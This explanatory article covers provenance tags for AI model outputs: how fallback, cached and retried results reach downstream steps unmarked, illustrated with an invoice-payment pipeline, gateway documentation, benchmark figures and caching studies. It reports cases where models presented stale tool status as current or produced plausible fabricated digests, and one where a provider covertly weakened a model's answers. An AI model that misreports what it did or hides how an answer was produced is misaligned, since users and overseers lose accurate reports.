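# Provenance tags for model outputs: telling primary results from fallback, cached and retried ones

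## Why a downstream step cannot tell how an answer was produced

A provenance tag is structured metadata attached to an AI model's output that records how, when and by what system the output was produced. These tags are useful because a request does not always return a fresh answer from the model the programmer chose. A backup model may have written the answer, or it may be a copy of one generated an hour earlier for another request, or it may have come on the third try after two failures. The text usually looks the same in every case, so whatever reads it next treats it the same way.

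Most of these models are large language models, which take in text (often images too) and return text. A program sends requests to a model through an API, an interface between pieces of software, and each request with its response is a call. Many applications chain several calls into a multi-step pipeline. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes the simplest kind, the sequential workflow, in which stages run in a fixed order and each passes its results to the next. One of its examples is a program that extracts data from documents, validates the data against a schema (a list of expected fields and formats) and loads it into a database. A downstream step is any later model call, program or person that uses an output.

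### An invoice pipeline

Suppose a company pays its suppliers automatically. The first step sends a scanned invoice to a model, which returns the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and a bank account. The second step matches these details to a purchase order, the third decides whether to pay, and the fourth sends the money. The company's primary model reads every field correctly on 99.8% of invoices, and its backup model does so on 97%. These figures are invented and stay the same whenever this example is used again.

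The two numbers amount to 2 and 30 misreadings per thousand invoices. The matching step will catch some of these, such as an amount that differs from the order. But if the order has no bank details, a wrong digit in the account number goes through to payment.

Now suppose the backup model reads one invoice in twenty. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 3%, or 0.34%. Without information about which model read each invoice, the deciding step can at best treat every reading as 99.66% reliable, which is slightly too low for most of them and much too high for the rest. The backup supplies 5% of the readings and about 44% of the errors. This matters when the company can re-check only some readings before acting on them, whether by a new query, a second model or a human review. With fifty re-checks per thousand invoices, picking at random would cover 0.17 of the 3.4 expected errors. Picking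 the fifty backup readings would cover 1.5, but the company can do that only if it knows which readings came from the backup.

### Gateways and harnesses

Two layers of ordinary software determine what information reaches a downstream step. The nearer one is the harness, the code that runs an agent's model and tool calls and controls what the model sees and may do. An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools as it goes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Cloudflare, a network company that sells tools for building agents, also includes building the prompt, loading memory, handling tool results and deciding whether the agent should continue or stop. In the invoice pipeline, the harness copies the reading into the prompt for the matching step. If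 it copies only the reading, the matching model receives no other information about it.

Another layer is the gateway, software between an application and the model providers that routes requests, retries them, falls back to other models and caches answers. Cloudflare offers one that takes a single line of code to adopt. Because adoption is so easy, the person who sets the gateway's policy is often not the person who wrote the pipeline. Cloudflare's *Automatically retry on upstream provider failures on AI Gateway* (2026) recommends gateway retries when the operator cannot change the program that sends the requests. The operator can configure up to five attempts, and the program's author may never learn that the policy exists.

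### The four origins

A primary result is an output that the requested model freshly generated under the requested settings and that the program accepted on the first attempt. An output that fails any of these conditions belongs to at least one of the other groups.

A fallback result comes from a substitute, used because the primary was unavailable or the program passed it over. The substitute is commonly another model, but it can be a rule ("take the largest figure on the page as the total") or a fixed default value. The triggers for a fallback can be very broad. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many providers, lists over-long input, moderation flags, rate limits and downtime in its *Model Fallbacks* documentation, and by default any error triggers a fallback.

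A cached result is an output that a model generated for an earlier request and that the software serves again. The strictest caches serve it only when the new request is identical to the old one. A semantic cache also serves it when the new request is similar in meaning. This is risky for invoices, because two bills from one supplier, a month apart, may differ in only a few digits.

A retried result is one the program obtained after one or more earlier attempts at the same request failed, for example because no answer came back, or were rejected by an acceptance test. An acceptance test is an automatic check that decides whether the program uses an output or tries again. For an invoice, it might check that the line items add up to the total. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a design of this kind for the results of tool calls,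 which are closely related to model outputs. The harness checks every tool result and releases the ones that pass to the agent. When a result fails, the harness sends the same call once more and releases the new result, which is a retried result, only if it passes.

These groups overlap. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes how LiteLLM, another widely used gateway, retries a failing call a set number of times and then moves to a different group of models, so the resulting answer is both retried and fallback. A cache that stores any successful answer will also store a fallback answer and later serve it as a cached one. Vendors also use the words loosely. LLMGateway's *Automatic Retry & Fallback with Full Routing Transparency* gives the example of a request for GPT-4o that fails at OpenAI and succeeds at Microsoft's Azure. Under the definitions here, that result is retried, not fallback,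 because the model is still the one the caller asked for.

### What the receiver sees

Web software reports the result of a request with a three-digit HTTP status code. A 404 means the server found nothing at that address, codes from 500 up mean the server failed, and 200 means success. A program that receives a 200 and well-formed text normally continues.

Primary, fallback, cached and retried results can all arrive that way. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* demonstrates this most clearly, printing the response to a request and then the cached response returned when the same request is sent again.

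| Part of the response | Fresh answer | Cached answer |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 200 | 200 |
| Model named | google/gemini-2.5-flash | google/gemini-2.5-flash |
| Text | as the model wrote it | the same, word for word |
| Identifier | gen-abc123 | gen-def456 |
| Total tokens | 135 | 0 |

Providers measure and bill usage in tokens, which are fragments of text. A token count of zero is the only sign in the response body that an answer came from the cache. Some header fields also show this, but few programs read them by default. The cached copy gets a new identifier and creation time, which can make it look like a new answer. OpenRouter lets entries live for up to 24 hours, so a program that judges freshness by creation time could mistake a day-old answer for a new one.

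To a downstream step, a fallback response looks much like a primary one. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* describes a gateway that tries one model, gets an error, then tries a second and returns the second model's response. After a retry on another provider, according to LLMGateway, the application receives the successful response "as if nothing went wrong".

An API can return a refusal as a successful response. Several of Anthropic's recent models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the caller then gets an HTTP 200 status, which indicates success, and a field marking the refusal. If the model had written nothing yet, the response contains no text, so a program that doesn't read that field sees only an empty answer. In *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute warns users of its model-testing tool that a refused task is still scored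 by default and typically gets zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The score from this downstream step then misrepresents what the model can do.

Information about how an answer was produced is mostly available at the time of the call. Anthropic's API names the model that answered and marks where the response switched from one model to another. LLMGateway lists every attempt in the response's metadata. The code that makes the call could read all this, but the information is separate from the text, and programs pass on only the text. OpenRouter's own sample code for fallbacks requests one model with others in reserve, then prints only the message text, though the same response includes the name of the model that answered. An invoice pipeline built on that pattern loses the name at its first step, and the matching step cannot recover it.

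A downstream step cannot work out an answer's origin from its text. When the backup model reads an invoice correctly, its output may be identical, character for character, to what the primary model would have produced. Even a check that catches some wrong readings cannot show which model produced a correct one.

The HTTP specification, an internet standard published by the RFC Editor, reserves status code 203 for a successful response whose content a proxy has altered, because knowing this may affect later decisions about the content. The same reasoning applies to fallback results, but the code doesn't cover them because a backup model's answer is not an altered version of the primary's, and in many cases the primary never gave an answer.

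Two studies have measured the trouble an uninformative 200 status code can cause in closely related settings, a data service and web pages. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four queries to one commercial search service, varying only spelling and format. With the vendor's preferred terms, the service returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of the vendor's "vp" returned zero. Writing a company-size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, exactly the number the service gives with no size filter, so it had evidently ignored the filter. All four responses were 200s with no error field. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) studied web pages that return a success code but contain a block notice, a bot challenge or an empty shell. Across 6,156 pairs of a claim and its cited page, treating every 200 as real content raised the apparent rate of "silent drift"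 in the cited sources from 5.8% to 21.9%.

Those are failures of content, where the response does not answer the request. They show that a success code is weak evidence about the response it comes with, but not how often a pipeline treats a fallback or cached answer as a primary one, or what the consequences are.

### Origin, sources and authorship

The word "provenance" covers at least two other questions about AI outputs, and people often run them together with this one.

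"Provenance" can mean which documents an answer rests on. *Data Provenance for AI Systems*, on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, uses the word this way. When a system that looks things up before answering gets something wrong, the engineer needs to know which passages it retrieved and which of those the model was given. The blog treats the record of what data went into training the model as a separate matter. *Data Provenance*, from the American research organisation RAND, is also about the origin and vetting of source documents, and it lists digital signatures and watermarks among the ways to check that a document is authentic.

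The other question is whether an AI made a text or picture at all. Watermarks for AI text are faint statistical patterns in word choice that a detector can pick up later. Content credentials are signed metadata that travel with a file and record who or what made it and how someone edited it. Both are mainly for people who come across content and want to know whether a machine made it.

The company paying its invoices wants to know which model read a scanned page, when, and on which attempt. Tracing the source wouldn't help, because the primary, backup and retried readings all come from the same page. A watermark wouldn't distinguish them either, because an AI wrote all three, though it might happen to separate out a fallback that is a fixed rule.

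### Origin and correctness

*PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which someone can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. That assessment is a separate step, because a "fallback" tag does not contain the 97% figure. Someone has to measure how well the backup model reads invoices and combine that result with the tag. The tag would be the same even if the backup model were better than the primary at this task.

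The tag also doesn't show whether any single reading is correct. In the thousand invoices above, with the backup reading fifty of them, about 2 readings tagged "primary" will be wrong and between 48 and 49 tagged "fallback" will be right. A program that accepted every "primary" reading and rejected every "fallback" one would pay on those wrong readings and discard those right ones.

A tag also describes only one output. If the deciding step runs on the model the company requested and succeeds on the first attempt, its decision is a primary result, even if the invoice reading it relied on came from the backup. To see that, the company needs the decision's lineage, the record of which earlier outputs and sources it was derived from.

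## Fallback results: when another model or a default answers

A fallback begins when the software handling a request determines that the primary model cannot or should not answer it. The provider may return an error or fail to answer within the time limit. The caller may have hit a rate limit, a cap on how much it can send in a given period. The input may exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests for possible misuse, may also block the request.

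The cause of a fallback affects how reliable the substitute's answer is likely to be. Outages affect whatever requests are in progress, so if they caused all fifty fallbacks in the invoice pipeline, those invoices would be close to a random sample, and the backup's measured accuracy of 97% would apply to them. If the cause was input length, the backup would read only the longest invoices, and its accuracy on those could be well below 97%. Classifiers select requests by subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they check memory, search results and files as well as what the user typed, so text inside a document can trigger a switch. An invoice for laboratory chemicals might go to a different model from an invoice for paper.

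### How a request moves down the chain

The software usually works through a list of substitutes in order. Anthropic's API lets a caller name up to three, and it runs the same request on each until one accepts. If they all decline, the caller gets the last refusal. Only a classifier's refusal starts this chain, and the API returns rate-limit, overload and server errors to the caller without trying a substitute. OpenRouter, by default, falls back on any error. A program that uses both a gateway and a provider's own fallback has two chains, possibly set up by different people, and one answer can pass through both.

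Callers can also let Anthropic choose the substitute based on the type of refusal. Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model, so the substitute can change without any change to the caller's code.

If a backup model has reached its own rate limit, Anthropic's API skips it and returns the earlier refusal. The documentation advises callers to reserve enough capacity on the backup model, because otherwise "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load".

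Fallback can also continue after the request that caused it. After a conversation has switched models, the API keeps a record of the substitute for about an hour and tries to send later requests straight to it. The later answers are still fallback results, but they contain no marker of a switch because no model declined those requests.

### What changes besides quality

When a fallback model takes over partway through an answer, the final text can come from two models. If Anthropic's API is streaming (sending the answer piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the text already written, but it does not receive the first model's reasoning or tool results from that answer. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts over. Whether one or two models wrote the answer can therefore depend on the streaming setting, which most people would expect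 to affect only speed.

Each substitute can also have its own output length limit and reasoning settings. Some models shrink large images before reading them, so a substitute might read a smaller, blurrier account number on a scanned invoice than the primary model would have. A caller can prevent this by marking an image as one that no model may resize. The API then rejects the request if any substitute the caller has named would shrink the image.

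The form of the output can also differ. A substitute might write a date in another order, or leave the bank account empty where the primary would have filled it in. If the schema treats that field as optional, the reading passes validation, and in the matching step an account number that the substitute missed looks the same as one that was never on the invoice.

### When the provider makes the switch

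When a company's own gateway falls back, it uses substitutes that someone at the company chose and could have tested. Providers also switch models themselves, and two did so publicly in 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs). In its launch post, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests, that it would tell users each time, and that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that its apps switch by default, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. API callers instead get a refusal unless they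 have set up a fallback.

A label shown on screen may not be included in the output a program receives. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes testers who ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tool recorded each switch between models in a separate log event, outside the answer text, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

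Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that, as a safeguard at launch, Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without switching models or telling the user. The company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. It apologised after a day of protest. Fortune (2026) quoted the new policy, under which flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason. Anthropic's revised system card records the change. Under the original policy, a tag naming Fable 5 as the author would have been accurate but misleading, because it would not have shown that the answer had been weakened.

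The word "fallback" alone no longer identifies which model answered, because there are now several fallback routes. Flagged requests to the Fable models go to Opus 5 if they concern biology or AI development, and to Opus 4.8 if they concern offensive cybersecurity. Opus 5.5 also falls back to both models.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek planned a broader switch, announcing on 10 September that from 14 September it would send every request for its V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a newer family, and charge Flash's lower price (DeepSeek, 2026). TechNode (2026) reported that API users received the same notice directly. One recipient posted the text, which invited customers to compare the two models and report problems (lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*).

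The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collected developers' objections. One pointed out that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing Flash in production. Another, who runs education software, said that every model change alters how closely the system follows its safety instructions and requires a new round of content review.

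The company then dropped the plan. DeepSeek's *Change Log* states that V4 Pro remains available after 14 September at unchanged rates, "in response to user demand". A customer who read only the email would be wrong about which model answers V4 Pro requests. The log does describe a smaller substitution, in which requests for the retired V4 Flash temporarily go to V4.1 Flash.

### How much quality a substitute costs

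DeepSeek claimed in its email that V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro "across all key metrics", but its own change log contains a counterexample. The table compares the scores DeepSeek published for V4 Pro in August with those it published for V4.1 Flash in September. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts, and the other three tests involve programming or long computer tasks.

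| Test | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| NL2Repo | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.7 | 31.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 42.7 | 36.8 (39.1 on text-only questions) |

If DeepSeek ran the tests the same way both times, the substitute is better at most of these tasks and worse at answering hard questions unaided. Whether switching to it makes results worse depends on what the pipeline does.

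For Fable 5, the most direct measurement comes from Agents' Last Exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the 5.2-point gap doesn't measure how much the fallback lowered the pass rate. The diverted tasks were largely science questions, and Fable 5 had sometimes done part of the work before the switch. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of the whole test, so the diverted tasks may have been easier than average, or Fable 5's earlier work may have helped. Measuring the fallback's effect would require Fable 5's results on the diverted tasks with the safeguards off.

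Rare fallbacks probably have little effect on a model's average score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, which includes Opus 4.8's answers to 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 by itself scored just over 7 points lower. If Fable 5 would have had the same lead on those questions as on the rest, the fallbacks lowered its score by about 0.7 of a point.

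Fallback rates vary widely by subject. Anthropic reported fallback in under 5% of sessions, Artificial Analysis found it in about 8% of tasks across its index, and Agents' Last Exam reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. A biology company that planned around the 5% figure would badly underestimate how often it was using the weaker model.

Stricter safeguards may also explain a result from Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work. After Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and re-released it with added safeguards, the model's score on debugging from system logs and similar data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on integration tasks fell by only 2 points. Mercor attributes the lost points to the safeguards, which could have caused substitute answers, refusals or both.

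### Silent fallbacks in a running system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures that nobody noticed at first, whereas benchmarks measure substitutions that the testers knew about. The failures occurred in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight model providers with automatic fallback between them, and sends its owner messages and digests. Over eight weeks from April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator looked healthy. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing something odd.

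Fallback contributed to at least three of the cases, but not to the two extremes. The 13-hour case was a run of blank replies, and the 60-day case was a disk backup that the operating system had been blocking.

In one case, a function looked for a registry file in three places, but the installation process had put it in a fourth. The function fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. The automated tests kept passing because their sample files used the same wrong layout. The fallback here was a component running in a reduced mode, not a substitute model, but the case still suggests putting the warning in the assistant's messages, which the owner read, rather than only in the log.

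Another incident began when the system stopped sending requests to its failing primary provider. Daytime jobs then used up the backup provider's free quota, and the evening digest failed two days in a row. The backup provider's response gave the reason, but three layers of software each removed part of it, and the owner received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

The third case is the clearest example of a false provenance tag. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, a simple rule filtered the source text instead and produced leftover headings. The program still wrote `"llm": true` to its status file, as it did whether or not a model had written the review. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

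In Wu's most striking incident, the system saved error messages as if they were answers. A malformed character in some scraped text caused a request to fail, and the logging code wrote the error message to the same output stream that the next step saved as data. The cache filled with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A model that was supposed to find themes across the owner's notes received these lines and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The system sent it out as a routine digest. The main fix was to send log messages to a separate stream.

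Four of the 22 incidents are this kind of failure, which Wu calls "fail-plausible". In another of the four, the assistant received a list of research papers with no label explaining why they were there, and announced a software release that had never happened. In a related incident involving ordinary answers, a program found each field by its line position, so whenever the model left out a line, every later field shifted by one. The model in that incident had not changed, but a substitute that formats its answers differently could easily cause the same problem.

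Tests did little to prevent this. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance, though guards added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring. The near-total failure of unit tests is partly a selection effect, because a bug that a test catches never becomes a silent incident.

The study has serious limits as a source of rates. It covers one system with one owner. Wu and Anthropic's Claude, an AI assistant that also drafted the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The study omits failures that were still undetected when it ended, so the true durations may be longer. Wu also suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The incidents are good evidence that fallbacks can go unnoticed for days or weeks in a heavily tested system, but they can't show how often this happens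 elsewhere.

### A default value that misdirected 267 queries

A fallback can be as simple as a default value in one tool. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, built a chat interface to a system that produces cryptographic proofs about clinical statistics. The model reaches the system through tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Each of three statistical tests has its own server, so a request for a job's status must name the test. When the model omitted the test, the status tool filled in `logistic_accuracy`.

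With the safeguard against this switched off, four models sent 267 queries to the wrong server about jobs that did exist. The server correctly replied that it had no such job. In 252 cases the model answered the user after that one failed call, without trying again. None of these answers claimed success, but 102 said that the job did not exist, 80 called its identifier invalid or not found, and 70 described the problem only vaguely. The models had reported the error they saw, which did not show that the tool had chosen the server by default.

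Qwen 3 32B was the only model that tried again, which it did in 15 cases. In four of them, it presented a stored status as current despite the tool's warning that the status might be out of date.

A second tool in the same system had no default. When Qwen 3 32B left out the test, this tool returned an error saying it needed one. None of the 24 calls went to the wrong server, and in four cases the model looked up the right test, called again and succeeded. Shanto and Ramanan conclude that a plausible default can be more dangerous than none. For the status tool, having the server look up the test from its own records removed all 198 of these errors in their three main models.

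Their interface also had a provenance tag, "[Backed by CoSMeTIC prover]" (CoSMeTIC is the proof system), which it added to any reply that followed a tool call, even if the call had failed. All 252 replies had this tag.

These numbers come from a laboratory test in which the researchers deliberately removed safeguards. They ran each question five times, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the 267 queries amount to far fewer than 267 independent cases. The default in this test also replaced a missing input, not the missing output that a default result replaces. Something similar could still happen in the invoice example. If the reading step filled in a missing currency with "EUR", the matching step would search for the wrong order and could report that none existed.

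### Whether to fall back at all

Some engineers think it is usually best to avoid fallback. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article for Amazon, Jacob Gabrielson explains why the company almost never uses it. He distinguishes fallback from failover, which runs the same work on another copy of the same system. By his definitions, sending a request to a second provider of the same model is failover, and sending it to a different model is fallback.

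His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products. The database holding them could not handle the traffic, so engineers put a cache on each web server, and if a cache failed, its server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and it locked up. The entire website went down, along with Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

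Gabrielson objects that fallbacks are hard to test because engineers can't easily recreate the conditions that trigger them, so bugs stay hidden until something else is already going wrong. Fallbacks can also fail, or add load that spreads the failure. He also asks why a substitute that is good enough to rely on shouldn't be used all the time.

Wu's exhausted quota supports much of this on a small scale. The last objection is weaker for AI models. A backup can be worse than the primary and still much better than nothing, and Anthropic sends flagged requests to another model because that model is less capable. Other customers also use a commercial backup model constantly, so faults in the service itself are unlikely to stay hidden for years. But the caller's own prompt, parser and checks go untested with that model.

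The argument for fallback is that users still get an answer when the primary model doesn't provide one. In its launch post, Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience" than a refusal, and test scores support this for some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another benchmarking firm, scored Fable 5 both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%. On the firm's overall index they were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. These comparisons overstate the benefit of fallback because a benchmark gives wrong and missing answers the same score of zero, whereas in a task such as making payments, a wrong result is usually worse than a late one.

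In the invoice example, the backup is right 97% of the time, so fallback is worth it only if an error costs less than about 32 times (0.97 ÷ 0.03) what the company gains by having a correct reading now instead of waiting for the primary. If the supplier will wait a day, that gain is close to nothing, and paying the wrong account could easily cost more than 32 times as much. Holding the invoice is then better, which is close to Gabrielson's advice to let the caller handle the error. But if a customer is waiting in a live chat for help finding a lost parcel, a slightly less reliable answer may be well worth having.

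If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it as often as possible in normal operation. The company could send a small random share of its invoices to the backup even when the primary is working. This would expose formatting problems before an outage and let the company measure the backup's accuracy on ordinary invoices.

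## Cached results: when an old answer is served again

A fallback changes which model answers a request. A cached result may come from the model the caller wanted, but the model wrote it earlier, for another request, so it can be wrong now even if it was correct when written.

### Kinds of caching

An exact-match cache stores each answer under a key, usually the full text of the request, and serves it again when a later request has the same key. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical design and gives LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models, as an example. The design works well as long as the key includes everything that affects the answer. Cloudflare's *Header Glossary* lists a setting that replaces the default key. If the invoice company used it to build keys from the instructions but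 not the scanned page, every invoice after the first would get the first one's reading.

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates semantic caching with the questions "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?". An exact-match cache would call the model for both, but a semantic cache can reuse the first answer for the second.

With prompt caching, also called prefix caching, the model still writes a new answer, so the output isn't a cached result. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from semantic caching by what the software stores. A semantic cache stores finished answers, while a prompt cache stores the internal state a model reached after processing the opening of a prompt. If a later prompt opens with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the model continues from that state. "Cached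 tokens" in a usage report usually refers to prompt caching, so a program shouldn't tag an output as cached on that basis alone. Some newer systems also reuse internal states from prompts that are only similar. Their answers are new but rest partly on computation done for different text, which makes the distinction less clear.

### A model of staleness and false matches

A cached answer goes wrong if the world has changed since the model wrote it, or if it belonged to a different question in the first place. A simple formula covers both:

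validity = (1 − e) × exp(−rt)

Here e is the false-match rate, the share of cached answers that belong to a different question, r is the rate at which the fact changes, and t is the answer's age. If changes happen at random and at a steady rate, exp(−rt) is the probability that the fact has not changed yet.

Suppose the invoice company has a model look up each supplier's current bank account before it pays, and caches the reply. Each supplier changes its bank details every 200 days on average, so r is 1/200 per day. With no false matches (e = 0), a cached account number is 99.5% likely to be valid after one day and 86.1% likely after 30. After about six days, the likelihood falls to 97%, which is the accuracy of the company's backup model on invoices.

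The same cache might hold readings of scanned invoices. A scanned page never changes, so r is zero and a month-old reading is as good as a new one. To judge whether an answer's age matters, a reader has to know what kind of fact the answer contains.

The formula also assumes that the answer was right when it was stored, but the cache of Wu's assistant was filled with error messages. If a backup model did the lookup and was right 97% of the time, the 30-day figure drops to 83.5%.

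### How quickly answers go stale

Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated rates of change for answers based on web pages. They collected 8,072 queries, fetched the pages behind them, and fetched those pages again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after a week. From the changes they fitted half-lives, the time after which half the pages in a group have changed. These were 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for financial facts and news, 16 days for company and policy facts, and 22 days for history and definitions. (The supplier's bank details have a half-life of about 139 days.)

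Historical facts don't change every few weeks, so these figures clearly include many edits that don't affect the answer. A small model judged 396 of the changes and classified 34.3% as ones that would make a cached answer wrong. A separate test compared answers generated before and after the changes and put the figure at 17.2%. The r for an answer is therefore probably much lower than the r for its page.

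A steady rate is also only an approximation. When the researchers fitted rates to the first hour and tested them at 24 hours, 3.3% of the answers their cache served were stale, against 1.4% when they fitted and tested on the same data. They attribute the difference to using a single rate, which can't describe both quick churn and slow drift.

A crude estimate of staleness reduced the share of stale answers at 24 hours to 3.3%, compared with 14.9% for a semantic cache with a fixed expiry time for each class of question. Adding a small trained model reduced the share to 0.1%, but that version found far fewer answers to reuse on two outside sets of questions. The fixed-expiry cache's stale share rose from 10.4% to 14.9% when it used a stronger matching model, because the model found more stored answers to reuse and the cache had no good way to reject the old ones.

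A good track record is also weak protection against stale answers. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied stored shortcuts that let a model skip the reasoning for a recurring type of question, much as cached answers do. Many systems judge such shortcuts by counting successes and failures. In one case, a change in the underlying facts cut a shortcut's reliability from 100% to 37%. It had so many past successes that the counting method never withdrew it, and it gave 2,427 stale answers by the end of the test. A detector designed to notice changes withdrew it after 29 stale answers.

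### How a semantic cache finds a match

When a request arrives, an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The cache finds the stored request with the closest list and computes a similarity score, where 1 means identical. If the score reaches a set threshold, the request is a hit, and the cache returns the stored answer without calling the language model. Otherwise it is a miss, so the language model writes an answer and the cache stores it with the new request.

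Similar questions can need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription". Mansoor and colleagues picked out 20 difficult pairs, such as questions about the price of an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 16 Pro, and all 20 passed as matches under their very loose threshold. When they also checked that both questions named the same things, 15 of the pairs were blocked. For the invoice company, the risk would be confusing two suppliers with nearly the same name.

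### Measured false matches

Xin and Abouelseoud replayed two public sets of requests through a cache at different thresholds. One has 60,000 chatbot prompts from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, with many paraphrases written by a model. The other has 150,000 web searches. Xin and Abouelseoud report errors as a share of all requests. The last column shows e, which is those errors divided by the number of hits.

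| Requests | Threshold | Served from cache | Wrong, of all requests | Wrong, of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 12.6% |

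For the chatbot prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halves the errors per request because the cache serves fewer answers, but the answers it does serve are no more likely to be correct.

The figures for high thresholds overstate the error rate, though. The data sets count a hit as wrong if the two questions belong to different groups, and the grouping is unreliable for near-identical questions. One supposed error paired "citi double cash credit card login" with "citi double cash login credit card". One person checked a sample blind, and a model classified a larger one. From these results, the researchers estimated that 82% of the supposed errors above 0.97 were usable answers for the chatbot prompts, and 88% for the web searches. That would bring e at the 0.97 threshold down to about 1.3% and 2.0%, respectively. Between 0.80 and 0.97, the same person overturned only 17 of 75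 supposed errors and found some "correct" hits unusable, so the high error rates at loose thresholds are mostly real.

Support questions may be much harder to match. In tweets to Amazon's support account, only 1 to 1.5% of matches scoring between 0.80 and 0.97 had received nearly the same reply. Some of the other replies might have worked equally well in different words, but many of the matches could still have been wrong.

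At e = 2%, a false match costs the invoice company about as much validity as four days of ageing.

### Setting a limit on errors

Schroeder and colleagues designed vCache to replace the single threshold with a limit on errors. The user chooses a maximum error rate, δ, and the cache learns how similar a new request must be for each stored answer separately. To learn this, it sometimes calls the model anyway and compares the new answer with the stored one. From these comparisons it estimates p, the probability that the stored answer is right for a request of a given similarity. It then calls the model with a probability of at least

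((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

With δ at 1% and p at 95%, this comes to 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. Four requests in five go to the model and one gets the cached answer, so 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 99% of responses are right. In practice the cache uses a cautious estimate of p, because the estimate is based on only a few comparisons.

The limit covers all responses, including fresh ones. In this example 5% of the cached answers are wrong, so a downstream step that used a 1% error rate for answers tagged "cached" would underestimate their errors by a factor of five.

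"Right" means that the stored answer matches what the model would output if called, so a cached copy of the model's own mistake counts as right. The guarantee also assumes that requests keep coming from the same distribution, and it doesn't account separately for an answer's age. In Mansoor and colleagues' test, 7.2% of the answers vCache served after a day were stale.

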